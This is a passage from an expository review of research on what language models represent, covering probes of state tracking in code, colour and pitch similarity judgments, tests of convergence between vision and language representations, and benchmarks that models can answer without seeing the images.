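Models trained on this task did something very similar. The researchers ran each model on two series that differed only in the first shuffle. At a chosen layer, they copied the hidden states for the beginning of one series into the other, then checked which final order the model predicted. The stretch they had to copy to change the prediction grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the model merges shuffles in pairs. Probe results fit this pattern, and the researchers found no signs of step-by-step simulation with either method.

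Some models added a shortcut: their early layers computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then determined the rest by merging. These models generally did worse than the others on series longer than those in training. Even the order of the training examples could determine which of the two methods a model learned.

These results complicate the idea that a world model continuously represents the current state. The models' middle layers mostly represent changes, and the state itself appears only at the end. The models still track the state, and the interventions show that they use their intermediate computations. However, Li and colleagues explicitly trained their models to output the correct order after every shuffle, and they leave open whether models use the same methods for ordinary language.

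Ordinary code rarely shows a program's intermediate states. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes this problem for recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. In the paper, one such network learned to track shuffles from code when print statements revealed the intermediate states. Real programs also depend on random numbers, outside services and other things that the text doesn't show, so a model often can't determine the exact state and has to assign probabilities to several. This may partly explain why Meta's recorded execution traces improved output prediction so much.

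### Looking inside models trained on real text and code

Models trained on ordinary text can learn simple bindings, such as which task belongs to which name, without being taught to. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested Pythia, a family of text-only models with published copies from many stages of training. They gave the models prompts that paired several names with tasks and included distracting text, then asked for one name's task. They also trained a probe to read the correct task from the hidden states. Whenever the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, they shifted the hidden state towards the probe's reading.

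In the finished 1.4-billion-parameter model, this edit raised accuracy from 32 to 75 per cent. It corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random edit of the same strength corrected 21. Early in training, the same method slightly lowered accuracy. The finished model evidently contained usable information about the pairs but often failed to express it. However, the tasks were written in the prompt, so the model only had to retrieve them.

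Values that a program computes were much harder to find. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed four code models for a variable's final value in Python programs that the researchers had run. When a model gave a wrong answer, the probe did about as well as picking at random from the values visible in the prompt. Edits that pushed a model towards the probe's choice were also inconclusive. In the clearest case, they corrected 49 per cent of errors, but a control edit with the wrong content corrected 33 per cent.

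This is a demanding test, since a model may make an error because it has lost track of the state. Results were better on a simpler tracking task, where the probe often found the right value when the model's answer was wrong, although it never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers. The researchers haven't released all of their data, so others can't yet check every result.

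In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied both correct and incorrect answers. They gave 16 pretrained models short Python programs whose answer was always a single digit. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the answer from the hidden state. They then copied that hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it.

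In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe typically succeeded about 11 layers before the model could use the information, out of 28 layers in all. Some caution is necessary about the probe's first success. A probe that guessed a digit independently at every layer would be right at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{28} \approx 0.95.$$

Real probes' predictions aren't independent from layer to layer, and Chen and colleagues got similar results when they required two or three correct layers in a row. The existence of the delay is still more certain than its exact length.

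Their interventions are more informative because they show that the model sometimes has a correct intermediate result even when its final answer is wrong. In some cases the model reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. Restoring the earlier hidden state corrected 48 per cent of these errors on average. In other cases the probe could read the answer, but the model never reached a usable form of it. Moving the early hidden state into the last few layers corrected between 22 and 38 per cent of those. This isn't a practical way to fix mistakes, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose which hidden state to restore.

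Qwen was also more likely to get the same calculation right when the program used a loop than when it spelled out every repetition as a separate line. For programs with two interacting variables, Chen and colleagues copied part of the model's computation in two late layers from the loop version into the spelled-out version. This closed 83 per cent of the gap between the versions in the model's scores for the right answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying from an unrelated program closed 30 per cent of the gap and corrected none. If the model had one stable representation of what a program does, its accuracy shouldn't depend this much on how the program is written.

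All of these probes look for a value at one moment. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, instead asked whether models represent how a variable behaves over time. In this code, `best` keeps the highest score so far:

```
best = 0
for x in scores:
    if x > best:
        best = x
```

Changing the third line to `if x > 0:` makes `best` hold the latest positive score instead. This small edit gives the variable a different role. The researchers used a list of 11 such roles from the psychology of programming to automatically label variables in nearly 127,000 real source files. They trained probes on five models, including the text-only Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

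The probes averaged 0.90 on a measure where an uninformative probe would score 0.50, and replacing the variables' names with neutral ones made little difference. But familiar code patterns explain much of this result. For variables like `best`, a simple classifier that used only short sequences of characters scored 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes. When an edit removed a variable's role, the probes scored the original program higher than the edited one in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs, compared with 75 per cent for the character-based classifier. But when the probes had to give a yes-or-no answer, they still assigned the old role to about 70 per cent of the edited programs.

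Vasson and colleagues also tried to change the roles of variables by steering Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Gemma 3 as the models wrote code. In one hand-picked case, Gemma 3 4B had written a function that only returned 0, and steering turned it into a working search for the item with the highest count. In another, steering broke a correct program by replacing a substring check with an equality check. Steering often changed the roles, but doing so usually made the code incorrect. When the researchers counted only role changes where the code still passed the tests, steering had no clear overall advantage over pushing the hidden states in a random direction.

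## Colour, pitch and image similarity in text-trained models

Text can specify a program completely, but it can't show anyone what orange looks like. It can still convey that orange is closer to red than to blue. A text-only model that has picked up enough of these relations should treat two colours as similar when people see them as similar. Researchers test this in four steps:

1. They choose a set of items, such as colours.
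2. They get a similarity score for every pair of items from people or from a vision model.
3. They get a score for every pair from the language model, either by comparing its hidden states for the two items or by asking it for a rating.
4. They measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

Neuroscientists devised representational similarity analysis, which doesn't need a trained probe but compares only the relations between items. Turning a colour wheel halfway round would swap every colour with its opposite, but it wouldn't change the distances between colours or the score.

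### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to 18 English colour terms. They placed each term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Each term's position came from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. To represent the terms in language, they used the hidden states of three early text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, for colour terms in sentences like "the skirt is red".

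They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which takes two pairs of colours at a time and asks whether both sides agree on which pair is more alike:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.24, equivalent to about 62 per cent agreement, compared with 50 per cent from guessing. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer significant.

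Much of this structure is already present in simple word statistics. FastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, scored 0.23, while BERT averaged 0.19 across its layers. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, but that comparison favours BERT because it picks the highest of many layers, and FastText has only one set of word vectors to test. Larger versions of BERT did score higher, from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest, so better language models seem to extract more of this structure.

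Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from hidden states to CIELAB. It explained more of the variation in colour than a control with shuffled colours did, by 76 to 78 percentage points for the three models and 70 to 72 for the simple statistics. This test is weaker than it looks because the map's inputs contain information from people who could see the colour samples. If half of them called a sample "blue" and half called it "green", the researchers averaged the hidden states for the two words. Even random lists of numbers for the words might therefore have done well.

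The scores also depended on how people use each word. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched perception less well, and terms that often directly describe a noun matched it better. In preliminary tests, models also trained on images or video scored about the same as the text-only ones.

### Similarity judgments across six senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours are on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the results with human data. This table gives the highest correlation for each sense.

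| Sense | How the prompt described each item | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibels | 0.8–0.9 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Hexadecimal colour code | 0.8–0.9 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Name, such as "quinine" | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Name of an instrument | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

For pitch and consonants, the researchers could compare GPT-4's agreement with the human raters to the agreement between two halves of those raters, which was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 predicted the average person's judgment about as well as other people did.

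The three highest scores all come from prompts that described the items with numbers. That matters because a model can compare two numbers without knowing anything about how the things they measure look or sound. A hexadecimal code such as `#ff9b00` gives the amounts of red, green and blue light, here 255, 155 and 0. Every colour prompt included the same three pairs with their human ratings as examples, and the ordinary geometric distance between the codes predicts those ratings almost perfectly:

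| Colour codes | Distance between codes | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| `#ff5700` and `#ff9b00` | 68 | 0.76 |
| `#b3ff00` and `#00ff61` | 204 | 0.45 |
| `#FF0000` and `#00b2ff` | 402 | 0.02 |

A model could do well on colour by subtracting one colour code from another. Marjieh and colleagues converted GPT-4's ratings into a map, with similar colours close together, and got the colour wheel, but the codes alone might have produced something very similar. The lower scores for consonants, taste and timbre are in some ways better evidence, because a model can't calculate what an oboe sounds like from the word "oboe".

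Pitch is more interesting because subtraction alone would miss an important part of how people hear it. The test used notes spanning two octaves in semitone steps. People generally hear two notes as less alike the further apart they are, but Western listeners hear a note and its octave, 12 semitones higher and twice the frequency, as especially similar. The GPT models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly 12 semitones. A map of GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral that rises with pitch and completes one turn per octave, much like the one psychologists draw for human pitch perception. None of the three example pairs in the prompt was an octave apart (they were 9, 4 and 15 semitones apart), so the models must already have had this knowledge. Because GPT-3 never learned from images or sound, the spiral is the study's clearest evidence of what a model can learn from text.

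### What the results put a lower bound on

Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. Whatever a text-only model recovers about perception must have been in its training text, and a better model or prompt might recover more. This argument doesn't hold for GPT-4, which was also trained on images. The bound also covers more than ordinary language, because the prompts included human ratings and, for three senses, physical measurements.

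GPT-4's lead over the average of the two older models was 0.15 on colour, 0.16 on pitch and taste, and 0.14 on consonants. It had no such lead on loudness or timbre. If images had helped, one might expect the largest gain to be on colour, so the researchers credit richer training text instead. That seems plausible, though the test gives colours as codes, which leaves little room for visual experience to help.

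In a second experiment, GPT-4 chose names for 330 colours. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 drew this distinction when prompted in Russian. But some of its choices were odd. In English, "turquoise" was its main choice for 46 colours, but people's main choice for only 15.

Web pages are a likely source of knowledge about what colour codes mean, since they contain the codes close to prose about what the page shows. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly 71 colour codes went with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human raters. For individual concepts, its correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.08 to 0.93.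 Subtracting one code from another wouldn't help with this task, because the model has to connect each code to a word, but GPT-4's training on images could have helped.

### Inferring the structure or recalling it

Books and websites describe colour wheels and octaves in detail, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when Marjieh and colleagues asked it to explain its ratings. The pitch data were new, so it can't have memorised them, but it may well have recalled the principle of octave similarity from such descriptions and applied it to new pairs of notes. To do that, the model has to detect that one frequency is double another, which takes more than repeating a sentence. But this doesn't show that the model discovered octave similarity from the way people write about music.

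A 2022 experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick better separates recall of colour names from knowledge of how colours relate to each other. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and asked it to name colours from another part. They then repeated the test after systematically changing which code went with which name, so that memorised names would be wrong but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did equally well, with the right name among its top three answers 36 per cent of the time.

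Patel and Pavlick did the same with directions in a small grid made of typed characters. GPT-3 could extend a few examples of words like "left" and "north" to other directions, even when the directions were rotated, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that smaller models couldn't. When the directions were scrambled instead, GPT-3 failed too, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). If the model had only been learning new labels from the prompt, scrambled ones should have been no harder. The difference is good evidence that GPT-3 used relations it had learned from text, although the 36 per cent figure suggests that its knowledge of colour was patchy.

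### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared language models with vision models rather than with people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of the real world, with pictures and sentences being like different shadows of the same things.

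They give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Some training methods make the similarity between two items $a$ and $b$ approach

$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which is high if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Events then occur together equally often in both forms, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colour. They measured which colours occur within a few pixels of each other in photographs, and got roughly the same arrangement of colours as from a text-only model.

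Real captions don't meet the assumption, since they leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect convergence only to the extent that images and text share information. They also expect it to increase with scale, because the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer internal representations will work for all of them.

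To test the hypothesis, they took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and checked whether both had the same nearest neighbours. If $S_{\text{image}}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ pictures closest to picture $i$, and $S_{\text{text}}(i)$ is the same for captions, the mutual nearest-neighbour score for $n$ pairs is

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_{\text{image}}(i)\cap S_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

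Here is an invented example with five captioned pictures and $k=2$:

| Caption | Two nearest pictures | Two nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | Horse, tractor | Cat, horse | 1 of 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | Dog, horse | Dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| Horse in a field | Tractor, dog | Dog, tractor | 2 of 2 |
| Tractor in a field | Horse, dog | Horse, bus | 1 of 2 |
| Bus in a street | Tractor, cat | Tractor, horse | 1 of 2 |

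The score is $(0.5+1+1+0.5+0.5)/5 = 0.7$, only 0.2 above chance. The chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here because two neighbours picked at random from the other four would overlap by half on average.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and text from Wikipedia. They scored each pair of models by the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that both models had in common, for which chance is about 0.01. The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. The score rose roughly in a straight line with how well the language model predicted text, and it was higher for better vision models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

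### Does the result survive other measures and larger collections?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can score higher on measures of agreement for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. They have longer hidden states, which inflates some measures even for random numbers. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, any of which could match by chance.

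Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times and recomputing the best match each time. They then counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded the typical shuffled score. After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a global measure, which uses all the distances between items, but stayed at about 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. They call this an Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

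The size of the collection matters even more. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched collections of up to 15 million items and found that the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. When they set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language was stable. The models evidently agree much more about broad kinds of things than about close matches.

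This also affects how to interpret the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues measured local agreement using each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. Ten is about 1 per cent of the set, so they found what Koepke and colleagues would call agreement about broad categories.

Poor captions could explain the low agreement between vision and language models, so Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between images, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language models both represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently. This fits poorly with their result for images in the same category, which should be the hardest case, where agreement was 77 to 85 per cent of the level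 for vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also found some sensitivity to detail, since the images that people preferred for a caption matched the language model's representation of it more closely than the other images did.

Sound seems to match text less well than images do. Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models matched an audio model no better than weaker ones did, perhaps because the sound captions were so short. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that adding a cue such as "see" or "hear" to the prompt made a language model's hidden states more like those of vision or audio models, but the match with audio models was still weaker than with vision models. This may be because audio models learn patterns of frequency and rhythm that ordinary prose has few words for.

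### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward line. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models' ability said little about how well they matched a vision model. (On two simpler language tests the trend partly continued.)

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often barely describe the picture. They tested 21 language models and correlated the models' nearest-neighbour scores with their results on MMLU, a broad exam. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so caption quality mattered more than length. The nearest-neighbour scores were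 not significantly related to scores on a mathematics test, which makes sense if what the models share is general knowledge of the world.

With good captions, the best language models shared more than 30% of their neighbours with a vision model, about twice the original figure. CLIP's image and text encoders shared fewer, even though they were trained together, while two models of the same kind shared about 50%. This answers the objection about newer models but not the one about sample size, because each comparison again used only 1,024 pairs.

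People also organise scenes and descriptions of them in related ways. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs and, separately, of 100 captions for them. They concluded that the two sets of judgments converge.

### Moving a concept from one model to another

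Similarity scores can't show whether models use the structure they share. Murphy and Brostow (2026) used interventions to test whether they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the change to a language model's hidden state that most strongly pushes the model towards producing that word. They did the same for each of the 1,000 numbered categories in 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort photographs without seeing any text.

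They then used fewer than 600 category names to look for a rotation that would line up the two sets of changes. A rotation can't stretch or bend anything, so this can work only if both models already arrange the concepts similarly. Finally, for each category they hadn't used to find the rotation, they rotated the language model's change and added it to the classifier's hidden states.

The intervention made the classifier favour the right category in all 437 pairings of a language model and a classifier. Shuffling the words when fitting the rotation removed nearly all of the effect. But the effect was only 23 per cent as strong as the classifier's own change for that category, and two thirds of it applied equally to related categories. The right category rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. This is causal evidence for shared structure,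 which again consists mostly of broad categories.

The labels may be part of the reason. The classifiers were not trained on text, but people had chosen the 1,000 categories and sorted the training photographs into them, so the classifiers learned distinctions also found in language. Vision networks trained without labels still agreed with language models about which items are similar, but Murphy and Brostow found no sign that these networks shared this second kind of structure. They think a model may need to learn to produce meaningful categories or words before it can share that structure.

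## Connecting a text-trained model to images and sound

Researchers can also test for shared structure by joining two models and seeing whether the pair works. The usual procedure for pictures has three steps:

1. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns a picture into lists of numbers, typically one for each small patch.
2. A projector, usually a small network, converts each list into the form in which the language model receives its tokens.
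3. The language model reads the converted patches along with a question and continues the text as usual.

If $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f$ the language model, the probability of an answer to question $q$ about picture $x$ is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid x, q) = f\big(\text{answer} \mid [P(E(x));\ \text{emb}(q)]\big),$$

where $\text{emb}(q)$ is the question's own tokens in the same form. In the strictest version, training changes only $P$. If the pair can soon describe pictures, the language model must have been able to use what the encoder delivered. But the encoder may have done most of the work, or the question may give the answer away. To isolate the contribution of text, an experiment has to vary the language model's earlier training and keep everything else the same.

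### A single linear map

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used a simple projector, a single linear map that can do little more than rotate, stretch and mix the encoder's numbers. They trained it on captioned pictures and left both the encoder and the text-only, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J unchanged. They tested encoders that differed in how much language had shaped their training.

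| Encoder | What it learned from | Correct animal named (%) | Caption score | Questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 59 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet | Pictures in named categories | 43 | 28.5 | 39.2 |
| BEIT | Pictures alone | 13 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| NF-ResNet with random weights | Nothing | 0.4 | 5.0 | 37.4 |
| No picture | – | – | – | 37.0 |

BEIT is the most informative case because its training didn't indicate which things share a name. GPT-J usually named the wrong animal from BEIT's output, but the wrong animal shared 62 per cent of the right one's listed properties, such as claws or stripes, about as many as with the other encoders. Some of that overlap is expected, since all 50 animals in the test are mammals. Still, the caption scores show that GPT-J got some information about the images from BEIT's output, mostly coarse information like the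 broad categories on which vision and language models agree.

Most of the variation in the table comes from the encoder. When Merullo and colleagues replaced BEIT with a version also trained to classify images, the caption score rose from 18.9 to 45.3 with GPT-J unchanged. The questions are a poor test of how well the model uses images, because even CLIP added only about three points to what GPT-J scored without an image. Every pairing used GPT-J, so the experiment can't show how much GPT-J's training on text contributed.

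### The same test with larger language models

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected the same encoder to different text-only language models by training projectors of about 50 million parameters. They tested the combined models on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures. Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 31.9, 41.3, 45.3 and 43.4 per cent. GLM-5.2, with 743 billion, scored 56.8, though its training differed somewhat.

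Larger models could just be better at answering without the pictures, so Lee and colleagues also tested models with the pictures removed. GLM-5.2 then scored 42.3, compared with 12.2 for guessing. Within the Qwen family, however, scores without pictures stayed about the same as model size increased, so the larger Qwen models did make better use of the pictures.

The pattern is different on BLINK, a test of perceptual skills such as judging which of two points is nearer. On its single-picture tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent without the picture, which is chance level, and 50.9 per cent with it. Qwen3-32B, which is less than a twentieth of the size, scored 52.6 per cent with the picture.

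Lee and colleagues also examined where recognition takes place. A linear probe on the projector's output separated objects from their background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing, and GLM-5.2's 78 layers added at most 0.03. In a picture of a dog on grass, the dog's patches were already pushing the model towards the word "dog" by layer 12. Lee and colleagues conclude that concepts arrive from the encoder and projector, and that the language model translates them into its vocabulary. The probe alone doesn't establish this, because separating an object from its background is easier than knowing what the object is. But the finding fits the BLINK result, and it suggests that text training mostly adds the ability to use a picture's contents.

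### Which kinds of text help

Neither study controlled what the language models had read. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, did so in more than 100 experiments. They trained language models from scratch on known text, then gave them visual training. By default, this meant training a projector on a million captioned pictures and then fine-tuning on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of which came with pictures. They scored the results on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

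- General: everyday scenes and common sense.
- Knowledge: science, mathematics and exam questions with pictures.
- Text and charts: reading what is written or plotted in a picture.
- Vision-centric: counting, depth, spatial relations and visual puzzles.

The first experiment compared models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on eight amounts of web text, from none to 100 billion tokens. Larger models and more text generally improved results, but performance on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of training text. On the vision-centric tests, the largest models gained most from extra text, while small ones soon stopped improving.

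Next, Han and colleagues trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text. The models that did best on the vision-centric tests all scored above 42 per cent. Their training text was rich either in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or in descriptions of visible things, such as writing about art and food.

To separate these two influences, the researchers had a language model label short stretches of text as reasoning, visual description, both or neither. It labelled 97 per cent of the code as reasoning and about a third of the literature as visual. They then trained models on text containing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of each type. Scores kept rising until reasoning made up about 75 per cent of the text. A small amount of visual description helped, but adding more did little.

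A finer search over 30 blends put the best mixture at about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual description. With reasoning fixed at 60 per cent, the average scores were:

| Visual description (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.5 | 32.4 | 31.6 |

Scores across the whole search ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7. Every experiment used the same random seed, so there is no way to tell how much a score would change if the training were repeated. The general advantage of reasoning text is more believable than the exact recipe.

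### Reasoning and perception

Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model separate capacities for visual reasoning and perception. Visual reasoning comes from code, mathematics and academic writing, while perception comes from varied text in general and depends more on the encoder and the visual training.

The evidence for separating these abilities into two pairs is uneven. Across 105 models, scores on the general tests correlated at 0.37 with scores on text and charts, and knowledge scores correlated at 0.33 with vision-centric scores. Correlations between the two pairs were very weak or slightly negative. But even the abilities within each pair are only loosely connected, since a correlation of 0.37 means one ranking accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the other ($0.37^2 \approx 0.14$).

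As the share of reasoning text increased, scores on the reasoning-heavy tests rose in nearly the same way with each of three encoders. Two of them, DINOv2 and MAE, were trained on images without captions, so the benefit doesn't depend on using an encoder trained with language. Scores on the perception tests followed no common pattern.

Ordinary web pages were the one identifiable source of the models' perception. Models trained on them did best on the general tests and on those involving text and charts. They also came first on 1,861 new questions about which object a picture contained, with their largest lead on small and medium-sized objects. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because web pages mention a great variety of things, including ones that people easily overlook. That is plausible, but no narrower kind of text consistently helped, so it is hard to say what the models learned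 from web pages.

They also removed parts of the visual training. Taking out examples that train perception hurt the general and text-and-chart scores most, while taking out reasoning examples did little harm to perception and modest harm elsewhere. But there were 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples, and removing three times as much training would be expected to do more damage. The difference therefore may not mean that perception depends on visual training and reasoning on text.

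Another language model judged the models' explanations of their answers. As the share of code reasoning in the original training text rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the explanations became more than six times as long, but the proportion judged logically sound rose only from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent.

The largest experiment compared two models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks, with about 33 per cent reasoning text and 22 per cent visual description. The other used a "balanced" mixture, with about 52 per cent reasoning text and 15 per cent visual description. The last column shows results with an extra stage of training without pictures.

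| Tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture | Balanced, with blind tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | 50.90 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | 31.25 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | 22.60 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | 47.32 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.64 | 39.56 |

The balanced mixture scored highest overall, but its largest gains were not where the theory predicts. If reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning, the knowledge and vision-centric scores should have risen most. They rose by 0.67 and 0.28 points, while the two perception groups gained more than 2 points each. The balanced model also became better at predicting ordinary text, so it may simply have been a generally better language model. Han and colleagues see their findings as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but a general improvement in language ability would explain this result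 without any shared representation of the world.

### Questions that don't need the picture

Han and colleagues added a stage called blind tuning before the normal visual training. In this stage, they trained the model to answer the same questions about pictures, but withheld the pictures. After both stages, the model scored higher than it did with the normal training alone.

The overall gain of 0.92 points is about 70 per cent of the gain from a trillion tokens of better-chosen text. It was largest on the knowledge tests, while the text-and-chart scores fell. Part of the benefit may come from learning the format of the answers, but Han and colleagues think the blind stage also teaches the model to use what it already knows instead of relying on the picture. They advise against the blind stage because it encourages models to describe pictures that aren't there.

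Such shortcuts affect the tests on which reasoning text seemed to help. In *MMGist* (2026), models given no pictures got 66.7 per cent right on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Both tests belong to the knowledge group. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a similar weakness in CV-Bench, which supplies three of the five vision-centric tests. Without seeing any images, Qwen2-7B gained 13.1 points on CV-Bench after training only on the text of other questions from the same test.

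In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the problem in six well-known benchmarks. Four leading multimodal models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average without the pictures. The most extreme case involved chest X-rays. A text-only Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions and answers and never received an X-ray, yet it beat every leading model on a held-out test and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

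Telling a model to guess without the picture isn't an adequate check of how well it can answer from the wording alone. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the picture was missing than when they left the picture out without comment, so a score obtained with an instruction to guess may be too low.

The flat blind scores of Lee and colleagues are evidence that text training does contribute something to vision. Shortcuts are also avoidable. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks without the pictures or videos and passed only 4 of them on all three attempts. Running the 16 single-source models on tasks like these, with and without pictures, would show whether training on code and mathematics helps a model reason about what it sees or only helps it answer without the pictures.

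### What text models know about sound

A similar test with sound also measures what the language model knew beforehand. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AKB-2000, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds, music, tone of voice, pronunciation, recording quality and audio technology. Twelve open models answered from text alone and scored between 45.9 and 86.4 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent.

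They then connected eight of these models to Whisper, a speech recognition network, and trained only the connector. The last two columns show how well the combined models answered questions about real recordings in two benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR.

| Language model | AKB-2000 (text) | MMAU (sound) | MMAR (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 86.4 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
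| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 62.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 66.6 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.0 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.1 | 56.9 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 | 56.4 | 47.7 |

Lu and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 to 0.82 between their text-only tests and the tests with sound. In their table, AKB-2000 scores have a correlation of about 0.75 with MMAU scores and 0.79 with MMAR scores. But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the top five models and the bottom three. Among the top five, AKB-2000 scores don't predict MMAU scores.

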